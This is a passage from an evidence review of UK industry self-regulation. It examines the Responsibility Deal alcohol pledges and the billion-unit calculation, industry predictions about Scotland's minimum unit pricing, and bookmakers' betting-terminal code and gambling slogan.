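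The progress reports did not help much with that question. The researchers followed up the 93 plans in which the deal had played a likely or possible part. Companies filed reports on 92% of these in 2013 and 75% in 2014, and one in seven of the 2014 reports repeated the previous year's text word for word. The official form had also become easier to fill in. In 2012 companies had to answer eight questions about their labelling progress with numbers, but in 2013 they only had to describe their progress.

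### Why so many pledges offered information

A companion paper, *Are the Public Health Responsibility Deal alcohol pledges likely to improve public health?* (Knai, Petticrew and colleagues, 2015), examined whether the pledges would reduce drinking even if companies kept them. It sorted the proposed measures by how far each one interfered with people's choices. Of these measures, 60% gave consumers information and another 15% offered them more options, such as smaller glasses. The paper then collected 14 reviews of the evidence on such measures.

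Drinkers who can see the number of units on a label judge the strength of a drink more accurately, and women of childbearing age notice and remember pregnancy warnings, but the reviews found little sign that people drink less as a result. An alcohol industry research centre reached the same conclusion about warning labels, which makes the finding more credible. Some drinkers use unit labels to work out how to get drunk. In one experiment, reported only at a conference, people drank more when Drinkaware's posters were on the wall.

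This is probably because knowledge is only the first of several steps toward drinking less. A drinker has to notice a label, believe that it applies to them, want to cut down and manage to do it, usually while advertising and friends encourage them to drink. A higher price reduces drinking even among people who have never read a label.

Informing people has some value of its own, since customers are entitled to know what is in the bottle. But as a way to reduce drinking, it was an odd choice for the government and an easy one for the companies, because it put very few sales at risk. Knai and colleagues thought two of the pledges had more potential. Minimum purchase ages reduce drinking, though the best results came from programmes that combined age checks with law enforcement. In a trial in Shropshire, a third of licensees failed to follow their own policy. The researchers also called the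 pledged reduction in strength "promising if it is implemented".

### The billion units

In March 2012, thirty-three producers, retailers and trade bodies promised to cut annual alcohol sales by a billion units, about 2% of the 52 billion sold in 2011. The Department of Health's first interim report on the pledge, *Responsibility Deal Alcohol Network* (2014), predicted many hundreds fewer deaths. In December 2014 the government announced that the companies had passed the target two years early. The department's second interim report, *Responsibility Deal* (2014), put the reduction between 2011 and 2013 at 1.3 billion units.

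For each type of drink, the department's analysts used this formula:

*change in units = (2011 volume × 2013 strength) − (2011 volume × 2011 strength)*

Strength here is the percentage of alcohol by volume. The analysts added up the results for beer, cider, wine, spirits and ready-mixed drinks. Both halves of the formula use the volume sold in 2011, so the answer depends only on how strength changed, not on how much people bought in 2013.

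Beer accounted for 1.2 billion of the 1.3 billion units. In 2011 the British beer market was 42.5 million hectolitres (a hectolitre is 100 litres) at an average strength of 4.4%, which is 1.87 million hectolitres of pure alcohol, or 18.7 billion units. By 2013 the average strength had fallen to 4.1%, at which the same volume would contain 17.4 billion units. These rounded strengths give a fall of 1.3 billion units, but the department's more exact ones, 4.42% and 4.14%, give 1.2 billion.

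Holmes, Angus and Meier, in *UK alcohol industry's 'billion units pledge'* (2015), objected that this allows for only one response to weaker beer, in which everyone drinks the same amount as before. People might instead drink more of it, or buy the new low-strength products on top of what they usually drink. If they had bought 10% more beer in 2013, the figures would have looked like this:

| | Volume (million hectolitres) | Average strength | Units (billion) |
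|---|---|---|---|
| Beer sold in 2011 | 42.5 | 4.4% | 18.7 |
| The formula's figure for 2013 | 42.5 | 4.1% | 17.4 |
| If people had bought 10% more | 46.75 | 4.1% | 19.2 |

People would have bought half a billion more units than in 2011, but the formula would still have shown a fall of 1.3 billion. Any rise in beer sales above about 7% would have cancelled out the benefit of the weaker beer without changing the official result.

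An appendix to the department's own first report had given a similar example, an imaginary market in which drinkers move from beer to wine while both get weaker. Sales of alcohol rise by 5 billion units, but the formula gives a reduction of 3.5 billion. The analysts correctly explained that sales would have risen even more if the drinks had kept their old strength. But a minister who announces that companies have "removed" 3.5 billion units from such a market will mislead almost everyone.

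Beer sales were 42.4 million hectolitres in 2013, almost the same as in 2011 rather than 10% higher as in the example, and sales of alcohol as a whole fell by 1.9 billion units. The example therefore shows a fault in the formula, not that people drank more. There could still have been some extra drinking, because the British had been switching from beer to wine for years and might otherwise have bought less beer.

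### The change of method

The department had originally planned to analyse all drinks together. According to Holmes and colleagues, it switched to analysing each type separately after public health experts resigned from the group that monitored the pledge. They cite Mark Bellis, the alcohol network's first public health chair.

Analysing each drink separately reversed the result in the first report. Between 2011 and 2012, sales of beer and cider fell faster than sales of wine and spirits, so the average strength of the alcohol sold rose from 7.26% to 7.31%. Over the 71.8 million hectolitres sold in 2011, that increase equals 359 million extra units. The separate analysis removed the effect of the shift towards wine and gave a reduction of 253 million units, which is the figure the department published.

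The department had a good reason for the new method. The pledge was mainly about strength, and a brewer who weakens a lager does not cause other people to switch to wine. The department also reported that the monitoring group had agreed the method, which may be true if the group did so after the experts had left. But it did not report that the method had changed, so readers of the first report could not have known that the original method would have shown an increase in units. The choice hardly mattered in the second report, because the original method would also have shown a reduction, of about 1.5 billion units.

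### The tax records and other explanations

The second report's estimate was much larger mainly because the tax authority had revised its figures for 2011. It lowered its figure for beer sold that year from 44.8 to 42.5 million hectolitres but left the amount of alcohol in it almost unchanged. This raised the calculated average strength for 2011 from 4.21% to 4.42%, which made the fall that followed steeper. The estimate for 2011 to 2012 rose from 253 million units to 1,111 million.

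The department regarded the new figures as more accurate. Holmes and colleagues argued that a change in how the tax authority recorded beer in 2011 accounted for 870 million of the 1.3 billion units. If they were right, the remaining 430 million were less than half of what the companies had promised. The published numbers are not enough to tell whether they were right. Holmes and colleagues also cite a trade handbook that put the average strength of beer at 4.48% in 2010, which fits the revised figure better than the old one. But that does not show that the tax authority measured 2011 and 2012 in the same way, and an error of just 0.01 percentage points in the strength of beer changes the result by about 40 million units.

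Even if beer did get weaker, the reason may have been tax rather than the pledge. In 2011 the government raised the tax on strong beer and cut it on weak beer, which gave brewers a reason to make weaker beer whether or not they had signed up to the pledge. A later tax change suggests that the effect could be substantial. Oxford Economics' *Alcohol duty review evaluation* estimates that lower duty on weaker drinks from August 2023 led people to switch to weaker beer, which removed 150 to 200 million units of alcohol a year.

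Two of the critics' other objections carry less weight. Beer had long been getting weaker, but its strength fell only from 4.57% to 4.48% over the ten years to 2010, far too slowly to explain the fall the department reported. The market research data missed some discount shops and all of Northern Ireland, and their coverage got worse between 2011 and 2013. But the department took its beer figures from tax records and used the market research data for the strength of wine, cider and spirits.

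### The case for the deal

Part of Lansley's argument, quoted in *Comparative institutional analysis for public health*, was that "we shouldn't be scared to use the reach of businesses". The best evidence for this view is in the brewers' reports to the department. AB InBev cut the strength of Stella Artois, Budweiser and Beck's from 5% to 4.8% and calculated that this removed 111 million units of alcohol. Heineken weakened Strongbow cider and John Smith's bitter. A change like this affects every customer, including those who ignore health advice, and the companies could make it without waiting for Parliament.

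These figures come from the companies themselves and have the same weakness as the official formula. Carlsberg warned that its reductions might not reach the totals it quoted, because people were drinking less anyway. Other signatories were vaguer or mostly added new products. In their 2014 progress reports on the units pledge, 56% described launching low-alcohol drinks and 67% promoting them, while fewer reported reducing the alcohol in drinks they already sold.

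Officials also had practical reasons to like partnership. One told Hawkins and McCambridge that without the industry, government would be left with nothing but regulation, when it might want to be "more imaginative". Another thought staff cuts had added to the appeal, because new laws take a lot of preparation. Jeremy Hunt, who succeeded Lansley, said in *New Responsibility Deal alcohol pledges published* that the deal "has made real progress". In Harpers' *Drinks trade on track to remove 1 billion units of alcohol* (2014), Ashworth welcomed the removal of the first 253 million units. He headed the Portman Group and chaired the alcohol network, so he was speaking for both the industry and the scheme meant to hold it to its promises. The brewers' trade association had also committed money towards the monitoring.

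The government was less convincing when asked in Parliament for evidence that the industry had caused the reduction. The minister replied in *Alcoholic Drinks* (Ellison, 2014) that the monitoring group had agreed the method, and then explained the calculation. The calculation can show that drinks got weaker but not why, although the department's own test required proof that any reduction had resulted from the pledge.

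The Portman Group accused the London researchers of a "track record of campaigning against voluntary agreements" and of ignoring official data. The researchers replied in *Knai and colleagues' response to comments of the Portman Group* (2015) that they had studied what makes such agreements work and had examined the data companies supplied. The accusation of bias is hard to reconcile with their funding, which came from the Department of Health. However, the researchers concluded by calling for alcohol to be more expensive and harder to buy, which goes beyond what their additionality study could establish.

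Holmes and colleagues wrote that their criticism "does not imply the Billion Unit pledge is necessarily bad for public health", only that it might be impossible to tell whether the companies had met the target. They wanted the department to withdraw its report and replace the target with things it could check, such as which products had changed, by how much, and how many of each the companies had sold. The companies already had this information, but the deal did not require them to disclose it.

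The deal could still have done harm by taking the place of something stronger. The companies announced the billion-unit pledge on the same day in March 2012 that the government promised a minimum unit price. Gornall (2014), in *Is the billion unit pledge just window dressing?*, reported evidence that the industry had threatened to leave the deal unless ministers dropped that promise. Ministers dropped it in 2013. This doesn't prove that they did so because of the threat. But the department's July 2014 plans for reducing early deaths mentioned only one alcohol measure, the billion-unit pledge. The alcohol network closed in 2015 with little publicity.

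## How the alcohol industry argued against minimum pricing in Scotland

Ministers dropped minimum unit pricing in England in 2013, but Scotland had already passed a minimum pricing law, which took effect in May 2018. A minimum unit price is the lowest price a shop or pub may legally charge for each unit of alcohol. At Scotland's first rate of 50p, a three-litre bottle of cider containing 22 units had to cost at least £11. A tax rise could not have guaranteed that price, because a supermarket can absorb a tax. The extra money from a minimum price also stays with the retailer instead of going to the government.

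The law mainly affected shops. Public Health Scotland's final evaluation, *Evaluating the impact of minimum unit pricing for alcohol in Scotland* (2023), reports that just under half of the alcohol sold in shops in 2017 cost less than 50p a unit. Pubs and bars charged £1.08 a unit on average. Many bar and nightclub operators reportedly wanted a higher minimum price, which would have cost them little and raised supermarket prices.

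The Scottish Government consulted on the idea in 2008, and the Scottish Parliament passed the Act in June 2012. The Scotch Whisky Association, the distillers' trade body, then led a court challenge that lasted until November 2017. The UK Supreme Court accepted that a minimum price distorts the market and affects some producers and retailers more than others, but ruled that the law was a proportionate way to reduce harm to health. The judges reached this view partly because ministers had to report on the law's effects after five years and the law would lapse after six unless Parliament voted to keep it. Parliament kept it, and the rate rose to 65p in September 2024.

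Minimum pricing is a rare case where the companies put their predictions in writing, ten years before the law began, and the Act required ministers to evaluate its effects.

### What the companies told the government in 2008

In *Industry Use of Evidence to Influence Alcohol Policy* (2013), McCambridge, Hawkins and Holden examined 27 submissions to the consultation from producers, retailers and trade bodies, and compared the main claims with a leading international review of alcohol policy research. The respondents largely agreed. They supported the government's aim of reducing harm, called for evidence-based policy, and wanted to deal with "the drinkers rather than the drink", as the Wine and Spirit Trade Association put it.

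The companies criticised the government's evidence but offered little of their own. Fourteen of the 27 submissions gave no references. Tesco saw "little in the way of evidence" that price affects consumption, although researchers broadly agree that raising prices is one of the most effective measures. The Portman Group mentioned "a raft of contradictory evidence" without citing any. It also claimed that research had "widely discredited" policies aimed at the whole population, citing a classic text that sets out that approach. SABMiller supported its claim that advertising bans don't work with a study of what 166 schoolchildren expected alcohol to do to people.

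The industry accepted much weaker evidence for measures it liked. Three of the four main supermarkets praised a project in the English market town of St Neots, where retailers and local authorities had worked together against under-age drinking. The project reported a 94% fall in the number of under-age people caught with alcohol. That figure appears to compare 32 offences over the first nine enforcement operations with two offences in a single later one. The number of offences per operation fell from about 3.6 to 2, or 44%. The project also reported 42% less antisocial behaviour, but it compared August with February, when fewer teenagers are likely to be outdoors.

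Instead of minimum pricing, the companies proposed education, public information, self-regulation and stricter enforcement of existing laws. Diageo suggested co-regulation. McCambridge and colleagues found that most of these, though not law enforcement, were among the measures least likely to work.

The study shows that the companies handled evidence badly, but a prediction made without a reference may still be right. A supermarket, for example, may know things about smuggling that no journal has published. McCambridge and colleagues also chose their examples to illustrate the industry's methods, so the study can't be used to rank individual companies fairly.

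### Which arguments researchers could check

Savell, Fooks and Gilmore (2015), in *How does the alcohol industry attempt to influence marketing regulations?*, reviewed 17 papers to examine the industry's arguments in more countries. The papers covered 1990 to 2013 and were mostly about advertising, but also about minimum prices. They identified 20 arguments and compared each with the evidence.

| Verdict | Arguments | Example |
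|---|---|---|
| Evidence against it | 8 | Self-regulation works better than law |
| No evidence, or nobody had researched it | 8 | The rule will cost jobs |
| Equivocal | 2 | The rule will affect some producers more than others |
| Partly supported | 1 | Policy should focus on individual drinkers |
| Not judged | 1 | Officials are authoritarian |

Some of the first eight arguments are not purely factual. For example, evidence alone can't settle whether a rule is "disproportionate", because people disagree about how much freedom they would give up for better health.

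Seven of the companies' 20 arguments warned of costs and side effects, such as lost jobs or damage to public health. Savell and colleagues found equivocal evidence on one of these warnings and no evidence either way on the other six. The companies usually offered none themselves. A legislator who hears one of these six warnings can't look up whether it is true, and often the only way to find out is to pass the rule somewhere and measure what happens.

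### The predictions and what happened

Public Health Scotland brought together 40 publications on the law's effects, many of which compared Scotland with England. The table compares the industry's 2008 predictions with those findings.

| Prediction | What happened after May 2018 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on price are "likely to be ineffective" (Portman Group) | Sales were about 3% lower, and deaths directly caused by alcohol an estimated 13.4% lower, than without the law | Probably wrong |
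| Harmful drinkers "will continue to drink despite increased costs" (SABMiller) | The households that bought most cut back most, but there was no clear fall among dependent drinkers | Partly right |
| Drinkers will move to stronger drinks such as spirits (SABMiller) | Some heavy drinkers did, but total sales of spirits fell | Right for some people, wrong overall |
| Black-market and door-to-door sales will grow (ASDA, Wine and Spirit Trade Association) | Interviewers heard little about illicit alcohol | Mostly wrong |
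| Scots will shop in England (Sainsbury's) | Some did, mainly people living near the border | Right, but the effect was small |
| "Serious market distortions" (Wine and Spirit Trade Association) | Some strong, cheap drinks doubled in price, with little sign of damage to the industry as a whole | Right about distortion, wrong if it meant serious damage |

Some of these verdicts are debatable because the companies gave no numbers or dates. Sainsbury's, for example, described routes shoppers might take across the border but did not say how many people would take them. The evidence is also uneven, because the finding on illicit alcohol comes mostly from interviews and the finding on total sales comes from sales records.

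Some businesses also did worse than average under minimum pricing. Higher prices generally made up for shops selling less alcohol, and researchers found little effect on employment or turnover in the industry. But producers' revenue fell slightly, and convenience stores that had relied on strong, cheap drinks were more likely to report losing money. Researchers could not determine the effect on profits.

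Police officers, health workers and staff in homelessness services, who were not selling alcohol, also expected minimum pricing to increase theft, and some expected more drug use. Researchers later found no consistent effect on crime and only scattered reports of either problem. A company that wrongly predicts a rise in crime may therefore be sincere.

### How researchers estimated the effect on deaths

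Wyper, Mackay and colleagues (2023) calculated the 13.4% figure in *Evaluating the impact of alcohol minimum unit pricing on deaths and hospitalisations*. To do so, they had to estimate how many people would have died without the law. England's decision to drop the policy made this easier, because it gave them a comparison country with a similar economy and culture but no minimum price.

The researchers counted deaths from conditions that only alcohol causes, such as alcoholic liver disease, each month from January 2012 to December 2020. Their model predicted Scotland's death rate from its earlier trend, the time of year, the severity of pandemic restrictions and the English death rate. They estimated that the Scottish rate was 13.4% lower than expected after the law began (95% confidence interval 8.3% to 18.4%), equal to 156 fewer deaths a year.

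This result changed little when the researchers varied their method. Using only north-east or north-west England for comparison gave 13.8%, and leaving out the pandemic gave 13.1%. They also ran the model as if the law had started six months early, and the apparent effect shrank to 2.1%, which could easily have been chance.

The result for hospital admissions was much weaker. Admissions were 4.1% lower than expected, but the confidence interval included no change. When the researchers compared Scotland with north-west England, they estimated a 0.5% rise instead. Deaths and admissions from acute causes such as alcohol poisoning also appeared to rise, though the numbers were too small to be sure. If that increase is real, the Portman Group was partly right to warn in 2008 that such policies might encourage unhealthy patterns of drinking.

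### The dispute over the evaluation

Sandesh Gulhane, a doctor and Conservative member of the Scottish Parliament, asked the UK's statistics watchdog to review how the agency and the government had presented these findings (*Letter from Sandesh Gulhane MSP to Sir Robert Chote*, 2023). He objected to a government press release that cited 40 publications as showing that the law had saved lives, when only eight of them dealt with health and only one had found fewer deaths. The watchdog's chair, Sir Robert Chote, replied that the press release and the agency's summary had left out caveats from the full report, and both were corrected. He also judged that the report itself presented its findings "clearly and impartially", as Public Health Scotland pointed out in its *Update to Minimum Unit Pricing (MUP) for alcohol* (2023).

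Gulhane was right about the press release, but "one study out of eight" makes the evidence sound weaker than it is. The other studies measured things like ambulance callouts, emergency visits and prescriptions for alcohol dependence, not deaths across the country. The law could leave those other measures unchanged and still reduce deaths from liver disease, which accounted for much of the estimated fall in deaths.

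He also questioned the study's independence. The Scottish Government paid for it, and an adviser at the agency led it. Documents that Public Health Scotland released under freedom of information law show that government officials also commented on drafts of the final evaluation. These concerns are fair, and people who raise them about research funded by brewers should raise them here too. But the researchers had published their analysis plan in advance, which made it harder to choose a method for the result it gave.

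In *Minimum alcohol pricing evaluation is a 'whitewash,' says IEA expert*, the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, dismissed the deaths estimate as "a single modelling study based on a theoretical counterfactual" and pointed out how high alcohol deaths in Scotland had become. Deaths did rise from 2020, but they also rose in England. The claim that the law had no effect also relies on a counterfactual, usually the unstated assumption that deaths would otherwise have stayed level.

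A better objection is that England may be the wrong comparison. Death rates in the two countries have sometimes moved apart for reasons nobody fully understands, but they followed similar trends from 2012 until the law began, which is the main argument for using England. Even *salvaging minimum pricing* (2023), a blog post against the policy, reports that the death rate fell by about 10% in Scotland in 2019, the law's first full year, while rising slightly in England.

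The statistician Kevin McConway, whom Gulhane quotes, argued that because alcohol often takes years to kill people, a 13% fall in deaths in under three years implies an "implausibly immense" eventual fall. Wyper and colleagues cite earlier research in which deaths responded quickly to changes in drinking. McConway did not reject the finding, and still thought it possible that the law had caused the whole reduction. The law probably did save lives, but the estimate of 156 a year is much less certain than ministers made it sound.

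### Dependent drinkers

The industry's best prediction was that the heaviest drinkers would respond least to minimum pricing. *The impact of Scotland's minimum unit pricing for alcohol policy on people accessing services for alcohol dependence* tested this using interviews with 706 people receiving treatment in Scotland and northern England. The share of those in Scotland paying less than 50p a unit on average fell from 61% before the law to 6% within nine months. But the paper found no significant change in how much people drank, how dependent they were or their health.

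Some dependent drinkers said they coped with the higher prices by spending less on food, leaving bills unpaid or borrowing money. In this way, the policy harmed people who were already poor and ill.

These interviews are hard to reconcile with Wyper and colleagues' estimate that deaths from alcohol dependence syndrome fell by 23%. The interview study may have been too small to detect a modest change, and people in treatment may differ from those who are not. Much of the benefit may also have gone to heavy drinkers who were not dependent. The available studies don't show which explanation is right.

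### Scoring both sides

Health advocates' predictions should also be checked against the evidence. The Scottish Government's alcohol strategy aimed to reduce drinking, harm to health and social harms such as crime. Minimum pricing seems to have helped with the first two, but evaluators found no consistent effect on crime. Supporters who expected fewer emergency department visits were also wrong.

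Advocates can also fail to consider what would have happened without the policy. Scottish Health Action on Alcohol Problems (2026), a campaign group, welcomed a fall in alcohol deaths from 1,185 in 2024 to 1,152 in 2025, the first full year at 65p, as a sign that "the right policies can make a difference". Like the critics' argument from rising deaths, this lacks a comparison, and a fall of less than 3% in one country is very weak evidence about the effect of the price.

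More recent forecasts are easier to check against outcomes. Holmes, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *Public health impacts of increasing the minimum unit price for alcohol in Scotland*, modelled how the rise to 65p, and alternative prices from 40p to 80p, would affect drinking, spending and health. Wales raised its minimum price to 65p on 1 October 2026, and the Welsh Government's *Alcohol price rules change in Wales to help save lives* (2026) forecasts that this could prevent more than 900 deaths over 20 years. This forecast is more specific than anything quoted from the 2008 submissions, but few of today's legislators will still be in office to check it, so a forecast for the first three years would be more useful.

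Legislators could ask for such forecasts whenever someone supports or opposes a rule. Each forecast should state what will change, by how much, by when and compared with what, and it should be recorded before the rule takes effect. A review clause like Scotland's then sets a date for checking it. This would work equally well for AI companies' comments on proposed rules. A company that refuses to give a number may have good reasons, since some effects are hard to forecast, but its warning should then count for less.

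This method can't test whether a warning was right if the warning stops the rule from being adopted. If Scotland had dropped minimum pricing when England did, the predictions of a black market would still be untested, and companies could go on making them. Legislators who hear such a warning should check whether another country or state has already tried the rule.

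## British bookmakers' code for betting machines and their warning slogan

Between 2014 and 2019, Britain tried three ways of reducing harm from the gambling machines in its betting shops. Bookmakers introduced a voluntary code. Ministers then added a legal rule that players easily avoided, and finally cut the largest bet allowed from £100 to £2. The bookmakers had predicted that shops would close and jobs would be lost if the limit was cut, much as alcohol companies had predicted the effects of minimum pricing. The largest bookmakers also paid for a warning slogan, "When the Fun Stops, Stop", which researchers later tested in randomised experiments.

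### The machines and the £100 bet

A fixed-odds betting terminal is a gaming machine on which customers mostly play simulated roulette. Bookmakers began installing large numbers of them in 2001, after a tax change made low-margin games more attractive. *FOB-Ts in British betting shops* (Forrest and McHale, 2017) traces the £100 limit on bets to a code of practice that the regulator agreed with the bookmakers' trade body in 2003 to avoid a court case over whether gambling law covered the machines. The code also limited each shop to four machines, prizes to £500 and play to once every 20 seconds. The Gambling Act 2005 gave these limits the force of law.

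The industry therefore helped to write the limit that it later defended. Its trade body, the Association of British Bookmakers (ABB), reminded the government in 2013 that the existing rules were "founded on industry best practice" and voluntary measures. The £100 limit was very high. The machines with the next highest limit, mostly in casinos, took bets of up to £5, although they could run eight times as fast.

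Most people who used the machines lost little. The Commons Library's *Fixed odds betting terminals* (2015) gives a median loss of £5 and a median session of just under four minutes, but 10% of sessions ended in a loss of more than £60. The Gambling Commission, the industry's regulator, told ministers that about 6% of sessions ended in a loss of more than £100, and that a player could lose several thousand pounds in an hour.

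The bookmakers preferred to talk about average spending. In PoliticsHome's *Government acted on public's views on gaming machines*, the ABB put it at £7.55 a session, about the price of a cinema ticket, and pointed to its new code. The average was probably accurate, but the machines' critics were worried about people who lost hundreds of pounds.

By then the critics included the Labour Party, local councils, faith groups and campaigners who called the machines the "crack cocaine of gambling". In health surveys from 2012, about 7.2% of people who used machines in betting shops were problem gamblers, compared with 6.3% for online slots, casino games and bingo, and 0.6% of all adults. This doesn't prove that the machines caused the problems, since people who already gamble too much may seek them out.

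### What the code asked players to do

The Association of British Bookmakers (ABB) launched its code in September 2013, and most shops had all of it in place by 1 March 2014. *ABB Code for Responsible Gambling and Player Protection* (Salis, Wardle and colleagues, 2015) describes its main features. A machine would display an alert once a customer had played for 30 minutes or put in £250. Customers could set limits on time or spending before they played. Bookmakers promised to train staff to talk to customers who seemed to be in trouble, to advertise responsible gambling, and to improve age checks and self-exclusion, under which gamblers ask shops to refuse their bets.

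The code left the £100 maximum bet and the speed of the games unchanged. Players could dismiss an alert and carry on, so the code depended on them choosing to stop in the middle of a game, when many would least want to.

The ABB asked Mark Griffiths, a psychologist at Nottingham Trent University, for an early evaluation. His paper, *Responsible gambling initiatives and preliminary evaluation of the ABB Code of Conduct* (2014), used the industry's data for the first 15 weeks. Players set 10,721 spending limits in the first week and 1,557 in the fifteenth, a fall from 0.27% to 0.04% of all sessions. The limits they chose were typically between £350 and £450, well above the £250 at which the machine would alert them anyway.

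Griffiths also reported what players did when an alert appeared:

| Player's response | After the £250 alert | After the 30-minute alert |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped at once | 4% | 6% |
| Played on without adding money | 21% | 50% |
| Played on and added money | 75% | 44% |

Griffiths called these results encouraging because a "significant minority" had stopped or put in no more money. But some of those players would have stopped around then without an alert, and Griffiths had no comparison group to show how many.

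About 95% of sessions never reached £250, which Griffiths also took as a reassuring sign that the vast majority of people were playing responsibly. The ABB had chosen the £250 threshold itself, so staying below it is weak evidence that someone could afford their losses. The other 5% amounted to at least 185,000 sessions a week.

The report was more critical of the limits players set for themselves. Griffiths thought the decline in these limits was the most worrying statistic, and suggested player accounts so that people would have to set a limit only once. Derek Webb, who had founded the Campaign for Fairer Gambling, complained in *The bookies FOBT Code gets an F for failure* that Griffiths had written the code and was now assessing his own work. The campaign hired another academic, Charles Livingstone, who found the evaluation "almost unfailingly positive, in some cases in contrast to the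 material presented".

### The evaluation with a comparison group

Salis and colleagues, most of whom worked at the research institute NatCen, had a better way to judge the code because bookmakers in the West Midlands adopted it on 1 April 2014, a month later than everyone else. The researchers could compare March machine sessions in shops that had the code with those in West Midlands shops, which did not yet have it.

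Researchers found no statistical evidence that the code had changed how long people played, how much they gambled, or what share of sessions reached 30 minutes or £250. Merrill (2015), in *Bookmakers' measures are failing to protect gambling addicts, report says*, reported that players had used the voluntary limits in 1,400 of 3.9 million sessions, or about one in 2,800. A feature used so rarely can hardly change the average, however well it works for the people who use it.

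The alerts are harder to judge from these results. They appeared in fewer than 10% of sessions, so a useful effect on heavy players might be hard to detect in an average across all players. They also appeared only once someone had reached 30 minutes or £250, so they could do little to change how many sessions got that far. The evaluation is good evidence against a large effect on ordinary play, but it does not rule out a small effect on the people who saw an alert.

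The ABB replied that the study covered only the first four weeks and that "things have moved on a lot since then". This was partly fair. From January 2015, for example, players had to choose whether to set a limit before they could start. The Responsible Gambling Trust, the industry-funded charity that had commissioned the research, said it was too early to call the code effective or ineffective. Webb complained that the trust had received the report in May and published it only in August, after giving the ABB time to review it. Still, the trust did publish a result that was unwelcome to its funders.

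### A legal rule that was easy to avoid

The government had already added its own rule, which from April 2015 required anyone who wanted to bet more than £50 at a time to use an account with verified contact details or get authorisation from staff. Ministers hoped that account statements and conversations at the counter would help people stay in control.

Most players simply bet £50 or less. The culture department's *Evaluation of Gaming Machine (Circumstances of Use) (Amendment) Regulations 2015* (DCMS, 2016) compared two quarters of 2015 with the same period in 2014. The total placed in bets above £50 fell by £6.2 billion, while the total in bets of £40 to £50 rose by £5.1 billion. These totals are large because players bet their winnings repeatedly. Only about 1% of sessions involved authorisation at the counter.

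The department judged its own rule almost as generously as Griffiths had judged the bookmakers' code, concluding that the results were "broadly what would be expected had it had its desired impact". Forrest and McHale, who had data up to October 2016, were less favourable. They found that, after a period of adjustment, the extra money in bets just below £50 almost exactly replaced the money that had gone into larger ones. Sessions got longer, especially those that had already been long, and people played no more slowly than before.

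Forrest and McHale thought it unlikely that the rule had reduced harm. Large losses became more common after it began, but they had already been rising, so the rule probably didn't make things worse. It was legally binding on every bookmaker, but players could still stake about as much money in smaller bets.

### The £2 limit and the forecast of job losses

The government began a wider review in October 2016 and announced in May 2018 that it would cut the maximum bet to £2. Out-Law News' *Curbs to be placed on stakes at fixed odds betting terminals* quotes the minister responsible, Tracey Crouch, who called the machines "an outlier in the world of high-street gambling" because people could lose so much so quickly. In the House of Commons' *Finance (No. 3) Bill Debate*, the government said it had gone considerably further than the Gambling Commission.

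The Association of British Bookmakers said in *Commercial campaign against betting shops misleading parliamentarians* that a £2 limit "would result in the loss of 21,000 jobs". It had commissioned a report from the accountancy firm KPMG, which bookmakers used to warn that 4,500 shops and about 20,000 jobs were at risk. Machines brought in more than half of the shops' gambling revenue, so it was reasonable to expect that many shops would struggle.

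The ABB's article presented a risk as a definite loss. An MP who had read KPMG's report told the House of Commons that just under half of the "at risk" shops would make an annual profit of £20,000 or less. By the MP's account, KPMG had concluded that these shops would be "less profitable", not that they would close.

The report still influenced the government. Campaign for Fairer Gambling's *More evidence why the government should stop relying on reports* says that the culture department took assumptions from it about how many players would accept lower bets. According to the campaign, the Chancellor, Philip Hammond, also used the report's job figures to justify delaying the limit, and Crouch resigned over the delay. The government then dropped the delay, and the limit took effect on 1 April 2019.

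Official statistics published more than a year later showed much smaller losses. Zarb-Cousin's *Bookies’ warnings to government exposed as false* summarised the Gambling Commission's figures as about 1,000 fewer shops and 4,000 fewer employees, less than a quarter of the shops and about a fifth of the jobs that the bookmakers had said were at risk. Zarb-Cousin had campaigned for the limit and had an interest in making the losses look small.

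The limit probably did not cause all of these losses either. Shop numbers were already falling slightly before 2017, and some bookmakers had moved to having one employee per shop. William Hill alone decided to close 700 shops, which Zarb-Cousin treats as a separate mistake by the company, but a firm that has just lost much of its machine income may well close shops for that reason. Bookmakers had also opened several shops on the same street to get around the cap of four machines per shop, and these extra shops had less reason to exist once the machines earned less.

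A longer comparison also counts against the forecast. The last official count before Forrest and McHale wrote found 34,684 machines in betting shops. With a limit of four per shop, there must have been at least 8,671 shops, and the real number was unlikely to be much higher because most shops probably had all four. The Betting and Gaming Council, the industry's current trade body, gives a more recent count of 5,800 shops in Racing Post's *Tax proposals 'would close 3,400 betting shops'*. The total therefore fell by roughly 2,900 over a period that included the pandemic. Even if the £2 limit had caused the whole decline, a forecast of 4,500 closures would have been far too high.

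A rival forecast seems to have been more accurate. PoliticsHome's *The FOBT Group in action* reports Webb's summary of a study by the economic consultancy NERA, which predicted that bookmakers' profits would fall by about 40% and fewer than 20% of shops would close. The 1,000 closures were about 12% of the shops. Webb's campaign opposed the machines, and the ABB complained that commercial rivals were funding the campaign in Parliament, so neither side was impartial. A legislator with both forecasts could at least have asked why they differed so much.

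The claim that the limit would cost the Treasury money is harder to test. The government raised the duty on online gambling at the same time to make up for lost machine revenue, so later tax receipts reflect both changes. Gamblers who moved from shops to websites would also still have generated tax, but at a different rate.

### Who paid for "When the Fun Stops, Stop"

In 2014, when the machines still took £100 bets, William Hill, Ladbrokes, Coral and Paddy Power set up the Senet Group to respond to public concern about gambling. It called itself an independent body for raising standards. The companies funded it entirely, and its board had two industry members, two lay members and an independent chair.

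The bookmakers' group's main project was "When the Fun Stops, Stop", a slogan that began appearing in shop windows and advertisements in 2015. An advertising agency whose clients included gambling companies created the campaign. For the paper *When the Fun Stops, Stop* (2021), van Schalkwyk, Maani and colleagues collected the group's websites, advertisements, interviews and submissions to government, and two researchers independently coded how the group described gambling and harm. Knai and Petticrew, who co-wrote the paper, had also evaluated the Responsibility Deal's alcohol pledges.

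They found that the group blamed harm on a small number of vulnerable people and offered education as the remedy. Its chair said in a radio interview that the group had looked for something the industry was doing that made people lose their homes, and had concluded "that it wasn't". The slogan fits this view because it leaves the gambler to notice the problem and act on it. In the original design, "FUN" was much larger than the final "STOP". The group reduced the difference in June 2015, but "FUN" was still larger.

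The group also used its work to argue against new laws. In 2016 it wrote to the government review that eventually led to the £2 limit, citing its members' voluntary commitments as proof that measures outside the law could work "better, faster and at less cost to the taxpayer and consumer". The letter was a clear attempt at policy substitution, although that doesn't show it changed anyone's mind. Van Schalkwyk and colleagues made no claim about the group's motives or its influence on policy.

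### The industry's evidence for the slogan

The Senet Group said more than 80% of players knew its messages and that the campaign had helped over a third of regular gamblers to control their gambling. It told the government that millions of players had changed their behaviour. It based these claims on online surveys of about 2,000 adults each, which the market research company Bilendi ran from 2015 to 2017.

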